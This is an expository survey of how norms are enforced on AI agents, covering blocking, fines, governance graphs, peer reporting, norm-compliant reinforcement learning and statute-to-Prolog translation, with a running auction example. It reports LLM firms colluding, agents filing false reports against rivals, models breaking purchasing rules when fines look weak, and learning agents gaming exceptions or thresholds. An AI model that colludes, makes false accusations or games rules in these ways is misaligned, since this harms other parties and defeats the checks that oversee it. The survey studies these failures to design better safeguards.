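Blocking is therefore right when a program can recognise the forbidden act before it takes effect and the rule covers every equivalent act. The rule also has to be correct, because a wrongful refusal can be hard to undo. The house can refund a wrongful fine, but if it wrongly refuses B's bid in the last minute, the auction closes without that bid. Enforcement suits duties to act and norms with exceptions that nobody can list in advance.

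Sometimes the house can replace a duty to act with a gate. If every bidder deposits the amount of its bid, the house can pay the seller from the winner's deposit, and B no longer has a duty to pay that it could break. The drawback is that all bidders, including those who lose, have to tie up their money.

Everyone also has to trust whoever operates the gate. In a further experiment by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the system. An honest host prevented all crime, but a dishonest one let through 71 crimes by its own agents. It also upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents and rejected all 42 complaints against its own agents. When each organisation checked a shared, signed record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the record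 system they tested, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose the seller ships the item as soon as the auction closes, so that a winner who never pays saves 100. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for a sanction to deter an agent that cares only about its own profit:

- pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, S is the total loss that the sanction causes, and Δπ is the gain from the violation. If the two sides are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer either choice, so a designer should make the expected loss exceed the gain.

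If the house manages to trace and charge 60% of defaulters, the results are:

| Total penalty | Expected cost of defaulting | Gain from defaulting | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (rule 4 alone) | 0.6 × 110 = 66 | 100 | No |
| 150 | 0.6 × 150 = 90 | 100 | No |
| 170 (rule 4 and the fine of 60) | 0.6 × 170 = 102 | 100 | Yes |

On its own, Rule 4 would deter default only if the house caught at least 91% of defaulters, even though 110 is more than 100. With detection at 60%, the total penalty has to exceed about 167.

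A penalty of 170 leaves very little margin. If detection falls to 58%, the expected cost of defaulting drops to 98.60, which is less than the price of 100. Mistaken charges also weaken deterrence. If the house wrongly charges 5% of honest winners the full 170, paying costs B an average of 100 + 0.05 × 170 = 108.50, while defaulting still costs 102. The penalty would have to exceed about 182 to make paying cheaper again.

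In the formula, a penalty of 1,700 with a 6% chance of detection deters as well as one of 170 with a 60% chance. In practice, improving detection is usually safer than raising the penalty, because B may not have 1,700 and a mistaken charge of that size would do far more harm. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite research on human crime which found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

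The condition assumes that the agent treats the sanction as a loss and takes it into account. (Designers can also build penalties into an agent's own reward, but here the penalty comes from outside.) In the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared blocking with sanctions over five runs each:

| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
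| Sanctions, with uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, with certain proof from signed records | 260 | 9 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 |

The agent Anchor had a profile instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". It reasoned that a report against it meant more conflict, so S was hardly a loss for it. The other agents committed fewer crimes under sanctions, as the theory predicts. Detection was also much less likely than "certain proof" suggests, because agents reported only 11 of the 260 crimes in that condition. Since p is the chance of a report multiplied by the chance of proof, it was about 4% here.

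At that stage, agents could file reports only at the police station. In a follow-up where they could report from anywhere, signed records proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof relied on witnesses. There were fewer crimes with signed records in four of five paired runs. But the main offender, who received 54 of the 57 sanctions, typically committed another crime within an hour of game time, so the system needs to block violations by an agent like that.

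Other experiments suggest that results about people may not carry over to language models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players decide how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. When players can punish one another, people contribute about twelve tokens more by the final round, but the language models contributed slightly less. Fines also have little effect on an agent that cannot keep track of the rules. *Business Arena* (2026) fines agents that trade without the required approval. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no fines, but MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. A check that refused unapproved trades would suit MiniMax M2.5 better than fines.

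### A governance graph for two firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed their experiment on colluding language models around the deterrence condition. Two firms each decide how much of each of two products to make, and the price of a product falls as total output rises. The firms can divide the market without communicating if each specialises in one product. The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs.

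The experiment compared firms with no governance, firms with only a written ban, and firms under a governance graph. The graph is a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. Unlike a norm instance, which tracks a single duty, the graph tracks a firm's overall record. A firm starts as Active, can move to Warning, Fined and Suspended, and can return to Active if its conduct improves.

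A program called the Oracle uses fixed thresholds and no language model to check for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. Another program, the Controller, then applies whatever sanction the graph allows. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. If detection were certain, a 35% fine would remove the gain from collusion as long as colluding raised profits by less than about 54%.

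The experiment scores collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe):

| | Ungoverned | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written ban had mixed effects. It reduced the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

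The threat of sanctions alone was not enough. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction. The firms probably learned partly from being punished. Unlike the written ban, the notices also included advice on how to return to good standing.

A more serious concern is that the Oracle checks for dominance and specialisation, the same patterns that determine the collusion score. A firm could avoid both and still keep prices high in another way. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines account for some of that fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

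The rule format also has a weakness, because it uses one condition for both the duty and the sanction. Each rule specifies who must do what, under which condition, and what happens "or else". In the published example, a firm must choose its quantities independently, the condition is that the Oracle detects evidence of collusion, and the "or else" is a move from Active to Warning. Read literally, this rule gives a firm no duty to act independently until the Oracle detects such evidence, so undetected collusion breaks no rule. The format should have a separate entry for each condition.

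Fines had much less effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where firms set prices instead of quantities and a language model acting as a "Warden" decided the fines. Collusion changed little and did not always decrease. The fines came to only a few per cent of profits, so they may have been too small or too rare to outweigh the gain from colluding. In both experiments, profits stayed above the competitive level.

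### Agents that report one another

When no program can observe every action, the agents can supply the evidence. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* tests this in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents are "bad". Some are models fine-tuned on unrelated harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and others have instructions to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system.

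The simplest mechanism bans any agent that is reported. The fine-tuned bad agents soon began filing false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same models mostly reported real offenders, since a rival that overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone.

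The study compares four ways to make reports more reliable:

- **Checked:** a small language model examines each report, and only confirmed offenders are out.
- **Backfire:** as Checked, but a reporter whose report fails the check is out instead.
- **RepVote:** each reporter has a reputation, and a check takes place only when the combined reputation behind the reports against an agent is high enough.
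- **EscRepVote:** as RepVote, but each further false report costs more reputation than the last.

Under RepVote, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reputation of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), which starts at 2/3. One report from a newcomer is just enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets the severity of the penalty. If k is 3, a newcomer's reputation falls to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after two, compared with 1/2 and 2/5 under RepVote. The escalating penalty prevents an agent from staying credible by mixing true and false reports.

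The scores below are for fine-tuned bad agents. A score of 1 means that the mechanism does no better than banning agents at random.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire does worse than chance among the chatbots because it bans honest agents for a single mistake. But it is the best mechanism in all three settings when bad agents are explicitly told to abuse the reporting system, because they file so many false reports that they get banned. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, which makes it the best choice for a designer who does not know what kind of abuse to expect.

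These scores depend on another language model's judgement of who actually broke a norm. A stronger model agreed with that judge on 81–89% of agents, and the judge missed violations more often than it flagged ones that hadn't happened. Agreement between two models is only moderate evidence that either is right, because both may make the same mistakes. A model judge may be the best option at this scale for a norm like "no deceptive product claims", but the auction's payment rule can be enforced with better evidence, because a rival's report that B has defaulted can be checked against the bank's records.

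### Fines that work like prices

A well-known objection to fines is that people may treat them as prices. Gneezy and Rustichini found that when day-care centres began fining parents for collecting children late, more of them came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. If B sees 170 as the price of not paying on time, the sanction no longer expresses a duty.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found a similar effect in language models. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, under a regulation that required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the rule was stated as a command with no penalty mentioned, ten of the models complied every time. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine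 was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time.

The experiment shows that for some models a command alone works better than a command with a weak threat. The added sentence mentioned both a fine and weak enforcement, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The fine only equalled the $2,400 saving, so it could not have deterred a profit-seeking buyer even if detection had been certain. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time.

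One reply to the objection is that a compensation chain differs from a free choice. After B pays its 170, the normative state still records a violation, which the house can use to raise the next penalty or exclude B. This is a good answer for the model, because the duty and the penalty are separate entries. But an agent can still look only at the amounts, and escalating penalties matter to such an agent only if it expects to return under the same name.

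Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amounts out of the instructions for models that respond as Gemini 3 Flash did. That may help when the fine is too small to deter anyway, but a penalty an agent does not know about cannot deter it. For an auction open to unknown agents, it seems better to state the duty as a command and publish a penalty that clearly exceeds the gain. Evidence of enforcement can also help. With a neutrally worded rule and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of trials, but in 92% when its instructions mentioned that another company had been fined.

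## Norms inside learning agents

Gates and fines act on an agent from outside. A designer who trains the agent can also build a norm into what it learns.

Many agents learn by trial and error, and the usual model of this is a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each step. A policy picks an action in every state. In reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the total reward to expect after each action in each state and updates its estimates after every step. The model contains no norms, so if keeping the money brings more reward than paying, the agent learns not to pay.

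### Penalties, constraints and rankings

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each violation. Suppose breaking a norm earns 10 and keeping it earns 6. A penalty of 5 is enough, because the gap is 4. If the designer then doubles every reward, the task stays the same, but the gap grows to 8 and a penalty of 5 is too small.

| | Break the norm | Keep the norm | The agent learns to |
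|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, penalty 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 | Keep it |
| Doubled rewards, penalty 5 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 12 | Break it |
| Doubled rewards, penalty 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 12 | Keep it |

The penalty for a violation has to exceed the agent's gain from it, which the designer may not know. Benoît Alcaraz points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that no penalty is certain to work if rewards have no upper limit. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation is no better. A step that would have had a reward of −10 then has a reward of 0 if it breaks a norm, and a second violation brings no further penalty.

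Penalties can also be graded, so that a slight breach reduces the reward less than a serious one. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent falls short of each norm, adds up the weighted shortfalls over a planning period, multiplies the total by a strength β, and subtracts the result from the task reward. The designer still has to adjust β whenever the rewards change.

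The alternatives keep violations out of the reward. With a constraint, the agent maximizes reward among the policies that keep violations within a limit. With a ranking, it first minimizes expected violations, then maximizes reward among the policies that remain. Both methods give the right answer in the example however large the rewards are. If no policy meets the limit, the constrained problem has no solution, but a ranking still finds a policy with the fewest expected violations. However, under a ranking, even a tiny risk of violation outweighs any reward.

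### A theorem prover that checks each action

All these methods need some way to decide what counts as a violation. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules. It works like this:

1. A labelling function turns the agent's state into simple facts, such as where nearby objects are.
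2. Constitutive rules derive institutional facts from these.
3. The prover applies the regulative norms, using a defeasible logic that allows for exceptions.
4. If it derives that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent gets −1 on a separate violation score. Otherwise it gets 0.

The test was a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The player wins by eating all the food, and after eating a power pellet it can also eat the ghost for 200 extra points. The only duty was to be benevolent. Under the constitutive rules, moving onto a frightened ghost's square counts as eating it, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. Together, the duty and these rules forbid eating the ghost, though no single rule does so directly.

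Neufeld trained one agent with a weighted sum of the two scores and another with a ranking, and both learned the same policy. The prover could also block forbidden moves during play. These are the results over 1,000 games:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained with norms | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Trained without norms, forbidden moves blocked | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
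| Trained with norms, forbidden moves blocked | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Blocking alone works badly because it stops the agent from carrying out the strategy it has learned. Training alone leaves some violations. Combining the two works best. With both, Pac-Man ate only one ghost, by accidentally running into it while eating the pellet.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as compliant, because multiplying every violation by the same number leaves their order unchanged. This solves the scaling problem for the ranked agent, but not for the weighted agent, which still adds violations to rewards. If the rewards double, the weight must also double to have the same effect.

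An agent can learn an institutional distinction only if it can observe the brute facts behind it. In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, the agent estimated its scores from a few features of the maze. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the agent trained with norms ignored it, because its features counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour. With separate features for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and only 0.020 orange ones.

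Full compliance is impossible when two frightened ghosts trap Pac-Man. An agent trained with norms can learn to avoid some of these traps, while a program that only blocks moves reacts too late. The prover handles contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty is violated, less well. Suppose a winner must pay and, if it does not pay, must notify the seller. Since the agent can do only one thing at a time, the duty to pay forbids both notifying the seller and doing nothing. Both get the same penalty of −1, so the agent has no reason to notify the seller. Neufeld acknowledges this problem and suggests graded penalties.

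### Improving a policy under an obligation

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) treats obligations as constraints on the robot's policy and uses the reward only for the robot's mission. It states obligations in a probabilistic "seeing to it that" logic, which derives duties from the actions with the highest expected utility. The content of an obligation is a statement about probability, such as "with probability at least 0.85, the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches its goal".

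This approach has no constitutive rules. The designer attaches labels such as "hazard" directly to states, so in an auction "winner" would have to be a label too. Violations are assessed for the whole policy rather than for each run. A policy that avoids the hazard 90% of the time fulfils the obligation, so the runs in which the robot hits the hazard don't count as violations. This suits a robot with unreliable wheels, but it doesn't suit an auction, where B's failure to pay a seller should count as a violation even if B's policy pays 85% of the time.

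The algorithm needs to know the transition probabilities and works in five steps:

1. Find a policy that fulfils the obligation.
2. Calculate the probability of success from each state under this policy.
3. In each state, keep only the actions after which that probability is still above the threshold.
4. Switch to the best of these actions if it increases the expected reward.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

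In a test with four states, the method found the best policy. In a grid with six states, where the robot had to reach a target with probability at least 0.3, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best was worth 78.71. The method changes the policy in one state at a time, so it can get stuck when an improvement requires changes in several states together. Random exploration helps. For the obligation to avoid the hazard, the method found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

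Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that, without exploration, the algorithm always ends with a policy that fulfils the obligation. The proof has a gap, because step 3 assumes that the agent returns to its old policy after the new action. Suppose B must pay eventually, with no deadline, and earns 1 for each day it keeps the money. The first policy is to pay today. Waiting a day passes the check, because under that policy B would certainly pay tomorrow, and waiting earns more, so the algorithm switches to waiting. But tomorrow B is in the same state with the new policy, so it waits again and never pays. Small risks can also add up, since two changes that each leave a 90% chance of success can leave 81% together. The algorithm should recalculate the probability for the whole changed policy before accepting it.

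If no policy fulfils the obligation, the algorithm cannot start. If the agent reaches a state from which it cannot fulfil the obligation, every action is allowed. A winner that had missed day 3 could then take any action, unless the designer had stated the duty to pay 110 as a separate obligation.

### From written norms to a trained taxi

Alcaraz returns to ranking but determines violations by argument. His system models the stakeholders in an agent's conduct, such as a taxi company and the police. Each has its own constitutive rules, which turn facts into arguments, and its own view of which arguments defeat which. Suppose a self-driving taxi stops on a city road near an almost empty car park:

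1. From the raw state (speed 0, on a road, vehicle type "taxi"), the program derives facts such as "stopped", "on the road" and "car park within 40 metres".
2. The company's rules produce the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, and the police's rules produce the argument that there is parking nearby.
3. The ban on stopping on the road is an argument too. The taxi argument defeats the ban, but the parking argument defeats the taxi argument, so the ban stands.
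4. The taxi has stopped while the ban stands, so the program records a violation.

If there were no parking nearby, the taxi would still not comply with the ban, but the exception would apply and the program would record no violation.

The agent learns separate estimates of reward and violations. In one worked example, it has to pick up a customer near a car park:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
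|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent discards the two actions with violations and drives at 50. If each violation instead carried a penalty of 30, the agent would stop on the road, because 100 − 30 is more than 60. Alcaraz also recommends not discounting future violations when a task has a fixed end, because an agent that discounted them as it discounts rewards could reduce a violation's weight by delaying it.

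When every action leads to a violation, the agent chooses the one with the fewest expected violations, or the lowest weighted total if the designer has weighted the norms. A more flexible version accepts any action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the minimum. On a map with a shortcut across one square of pavement, the strict agent drove around the pavement, while the flexible agent, with a margin of one violation, drove across it. The margin applies to each decision separately, so on a route with ten such shortcuts the flexible agent could commit ten violations.

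In the main test, on a 100-square grid, the strict agent learned to deliver a passenger without violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. After training, the taxi no longer needs the stakeholders' models, so the company can keep its reasoning private. Investigators can reconnect the models after an accident to find out which norms applied.

### Duties that depend on the past

The taxi lost the two points because its state recorded the time only in blocks of five steps. Its duties change when morning turns into day, but it could not detect that the change was about to happen, so it took a step back instead of picking up the passenger.

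Duties that depend on past events cause the same difficulty, because a policy in a Markov decision process chooses an action based on the current state alone. If B's state contains only its bank balance, B can't learn to pay 100 on day 2 but 110 on day 4. The designer has to add the day and the status of the norm instance to the state. But if each instance has four possible statuses, ten independent debts multiply the number of states by 4¹⁰, which is more than a million.

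In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) divide the work between the agent and a monitor. Their simulated robot has to pick up goods in a shop and then pay at the till. The monitor stores the history and marks each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral, and these marks determine the reward. The robot observes only the current state, which includes whether it has already carried out each behaviour. Without this information, it could receive different rewards for the same action in states it could not tell apart.

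If each norm has its own reward, the robot can break one norm about the order of events and still collect the rewards for the rest. Rewarding only full compliance avoids this, but the reward is then too rare to give the robot much guidance. Tomic and colleagues also suggest stopping all rewards after the first violation. That would work poorly in the auction, because a winner that had missed day 3 would have nothing to gain from paying 110.

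Makarova and Abbas warn that turning some requirements on whole histories into rewards might take unlimited memory. The auction doesn't have this problem because its duties end on fixed days, so a limited record is enough.

### Learning to avoid duties

In a second test, Alcaraz removed the penalty for waiting while the taxi was empty. The taxi again learned to commit no violations and earned the maximum reward, but it did so by waiting until evening to collect its passenger. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and late taxis are exempt from the speed limit, so the taxi had learned to create the exception that allowed it to speed.

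Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. His remedy makes the agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made that exception less likely. The program records this responsibility and counts it against the agent if the agent later relies on the exception. Avoiding such conduct ranks below avoiding violations but above reward. For example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. A tram that maximises reward waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds, while one with the remedy leaves on time. The fullest version also accepts exceptions that arise while the agent pursues another legitimate goal, such as sharing energy with neighbours. It behaved correctly in all six test cases, while an agent that only maximised reward did so in one. However, the cases were very small and involved no randomness, and the designer has to list the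 legitimate goals in advance.

An agent can also avoid any situation in which it might have a duty. In Neufeld's larger maze, the ranked agent never left its starting square, where it had no chance of eating a ghost. Similarly, if the bank lost one transfer in a thousand, a ranked bidder would never bid, because only bidding risks an unpaid debt. It would pass up even an item worth 130 to it at a price of 100. If an unpaid debt instead carried a penalty of 100, the risk would reduce the agent's expected gain by only 0.1, and it would bid.

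Some avoidance is desirable, since an agent with no money should not bid. But Alcaraz's remedy cannot detect excessive avoidance, because the payment rule never applies to an agent that never bids, so the agent creates no exception to it. A small margin for violations would let the bidder take part. Where taking on duties is the agent's job, the designer can make that a duty too. For example, requiring an idle delivery robot to accept the next order would make standing still a violation.

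## Obtaining norms from texts and from behaviour

Every method described so far assumes that the norms are already in a form a program can use. An auction house, however, usually starts with terms and conditions in English, which somebody has to translate into that form. An agent that joins a community without written rules has to infer the norms from what the members do and what they punish. Language models can now attempt both tasks, with uneven results.

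### Translating a statute into a program

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a Prolog program, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) recounts. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and running it means asking what follows from them. Rule 3 of the auction, with an exception for items that still need an export licence, could look like this:

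```
:- dynamic licence_pending/1, paid/1.
winner(b).
day_3_over.
must_pay(X) :- winner(X), \+ licence_pending(X).
violated(X) :- must_pay(X), day_3_over, \+ paid(X).
```

In the last two lines, `:-` means "if", and `\+` means that the program cannot derive what comes next. B is the winner, day 3 is over, and the program contains no pending licence and no payment, so `violated(b)` follows. The first line allows the program to contain no licence or payment facts. If a translator forgets that line, the program stops with an error that somebody will notice, but if the translator forgets the licence, the program still runs and can report B for a violation that never happened.

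*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do better by writing such programs or by answering directly from the rules. It has 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each task supplies the rules and the facts of a case. The model either answers from these directly or encodes them in a Prolog program, which an interpreter runs. Some of the Prolog trials include worked examples.

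The most informative results come from a subset of 251 hard tasks. These are the best scores that any off-the-shelf model achieved:

| Task | Hard tasks | Best direct score | Best Prolog score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 47.0 | 95.5 |
| True or false claims about tax | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Housing law | 78 | 32.1 | 46.8 |

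The first two rows give the percentage of amounts that were correct to within a dollar. The other three give macro-F1 scores, which weight both possible answers equally. Guessing would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common, so no model did well on housing law.

Neither method is better on every kind of task, and the way Dou and colleagues chose the hard tasks favours the direct method. They had three models translate every task into Prolog twice, kept the tasks where at least one attempt failed, and removed unclear cases by hand. This selection may partly explain the direct method's lead on tax claims and appeals, while Prolog leads on baggage and housing despite it. The difference on tax owed means little, because the 95% confidence interval around 45.8 runs from about 31 to 63.

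GPT-5.2-Codex scored 95.5 on baggage fees with worked examples and 25.6 without them. All the baggage cases use the same airline policy, so an example program probably already contains much of the translation. Reusing a translation is closer to how an institution would work. In DeonticBench, the model translates the rules again for each case, but an auction house can translate its terms once, check the result and use it for every sale.

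### Agents that look up the rules

In June 2026 Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, tried a different approach on the same hard tasks, leaving out housing law. They put the statute in a file and let the model search it with ordinary text tools, read the passages it wanted and do calculations in Python. Their strongest set-up for most of the leading models, Terminus-KIRA, also makes a model check its work before submitting an answer. The results for tax owed were:

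| Model | Direct answer | With Terminus-KIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 8% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the tools help frontier models and harm open ones, but in their own results an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, had the best score, and Kimi K2 also improved. About a quarter of the open models' runs with Terminus-KIRA hit the ten-minute limit and were counted as wrong, so some of the losses may reflect slow servers rather than poor reasoning. The gains also varied by task. With the same tools, Qwen3.5-397B got none of the baggage fees right, while GPT-5.1 got 89%.

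The settings affect the scores about as much as the tools do. Without tools, GPT-5.1 answered 16% of the tax problems correctly by the direct method in April and 54% in June. The strongest models now in use are newer than any in the table, so these scores probably understate what today's best models can do.

However, better models will not remove one drawback of the agentic approach for norm-governed systems. It answers a single case without producing a set of rules that a monitor could run or an overseer could correct. A bidder can use the approach to learn its duties, but the auction house still needs the text translated into formal rules.

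### Mistakes at each layer

A wrong translation is easier to repair if the modeller knows which layer it affects. Three mistakes are typical:

| Mistake | Terms of the auction | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition read as a duty | "A bid must name an amount" | Treats naming an amount as an obligation | "I'd like the lamp" becomes a violation instead of a message with no effect |
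| A missed exception | "The winner must pay by day 3 unless an export licence is pending" | Leaves out the licence | B is in default for waiting |
| A fact misclassified | "The winner must pay 100" | Counts B's payment for another auction | B's default goes unrecorded |

Conditions of validity can be mistaken for duties because lawyers use "must" for both. If failing to meet the condition merely leaves the act without legal effect, the sentence belongs with the constitutive rules.

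In DeonticBench, Dou and colleagues examined tasks on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed at every attempt to write a correct program. In the problems about tax owed, between 42% and 52% of the errors were misclassified facts, such as the wrong filing status, in a program that applied the right rule. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from the wrong rule. That category includes both choosing the wrong statute and misreading who is eligible, so it does not separate faulty definitions from faulty duties.

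Exceptions become difficult when they have exceptions of their own. *Confidently Wrong* reports that frontier models answered all 43 of its ordinary eligibility questions correctly, but made errors on questions that required assessing several clauses and combining them across two or more levels of "unless". Suppose the winning bidder must pay by day 3 unless a licence is pending, unless the bidder applied for the licence late. A bidder who applied late must still pay by day 3. A reader who combines the two exceptions as "unless a licence is pending or the bidder applied late" would wrongly excuse that bidder from the deadline.

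The failures occurred across eight models from two providers, but individual models passed some of the test suites, and particular errors appeared and disappeared as the providers updated their models. This is a good argument for writing nested rules as code, because a program that handles the late applicant correctly will keep doing so, while a model that rereads the terms for each bidder may not.

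*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) tries to prevent such errors by making the model work in steps. The model first lists the parts of a traffic rule, with separate entries for exceptions and for whether the rule commands, permits or forbids. It then describes the situation in plain language, adding facts that the rule leaves implicit, explains how the rule maps onto logic, and only then writes Prolog. The entry for exceptions makes it harder to overlook an exception stated in the rule itself, but it does not help with exceptions in other sections of the legal code, where statutes often put them.

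The logic a model translates text into also affects the result. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 103 short arguments, many of them about medical ethics. The models translated each argument into a formal logic, a theorem prover tested it, and the models had up to three rounds to repair the explanation. GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, reaching a valid proof for 78% of the arguments. Logics designed for contrary-to-duty obligations led to more syntax errors.

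This makes the choice of logic for the auction difficult, because standard deontic logic was the easiest target but cannot properly express the relation between rules 3 and 4. The models tested are old, and newer ones may handle the richer notations better. The test is also limited because a prover can establish that a conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas mean what the English sentences mean.

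Only test cases can catch that kind of error. When Wiles had GPT-4 formalise four legal statements in January 2024, three of the translations looked correct but were wrong. One measured distance along the ground, so a satellite 400 kilometres overhead would have been zero metres away. GPT-4 also left time limits out of the code unless he asked for them. He recommends that models propose translations and people check them against cases with known answers. For rule 3, these should include a winner who pays on day 2, one who pays on day 4, one with a pending licence and a losing bidder who pays nothing. A translation that omitted the deadline would fail the day 4 case.

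### Rules that the records can support

A rule that depends on evidence nobody collects is useless, even if it has been translated faithfully. Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, studied this problem in drafting new rules. In one example, a restaurant keeps check-in records and wants an attendance policy. A language model asked to write one will readily produce a fluent rule that relies on tracking systems or staff testimony, though the restaurant has no record of either.

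Their system fills in a record with five slots before it writes any prose. For rule 3, the record might be:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | The winner of an auction |
| Trigger | The server logs the closing of the auction |
| Norm | Pay the seller 100 by the end of day 3 |
| Evidence | The bank's list of transfers with this auction's number |
| Procedure | At the end of day 3, search the list; if there is no transfer, record a violation |

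The system gathers candidates for each slot from templates, the roles and objects in the setting, the logs and a language model's suggestions. It discards suggestions that refer to things the setting does not contain. It then tries 200 changes to the combination, such as replacing the evidence alone or together with the trigger. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Finally, it turns the record into an English sentence and rejects any rewording that drops the required evidence.

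Kong and colleagues tested the method on 88 goals. A language model judged the quality of the text, and a program checked whether the rule could work with the available records.

| Method | Quality of the text | Workable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model for the rule directly | 68.8% | 0% |
| Full method | 81.0% | 51.1% |
| Full method without the model's suggestions | 67.2% | 77.3% |

The rules read better with the model's suggestions but worked less often. This drop was smaller when three people judged 48 tasks. They found 75% of the full method's rules workable, compared with 81% without the suggestions, but preferred the full method overall.

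The zero for direct prompting exaggerates the contrast, because the search penalises infeasible combinations and so optimises something close to what the check measures. A version that ignored the records when scoring also produced 74.6% workable rules, so the figures do not isolate the benefit of linking rules to logs. On 53 tasks taken from real policies, such as the GitLab Handbook, direct prompting produced workable rules 62% of the time and the full method always did. Those tasks were much easier because they already listed the required conduct and evidence.

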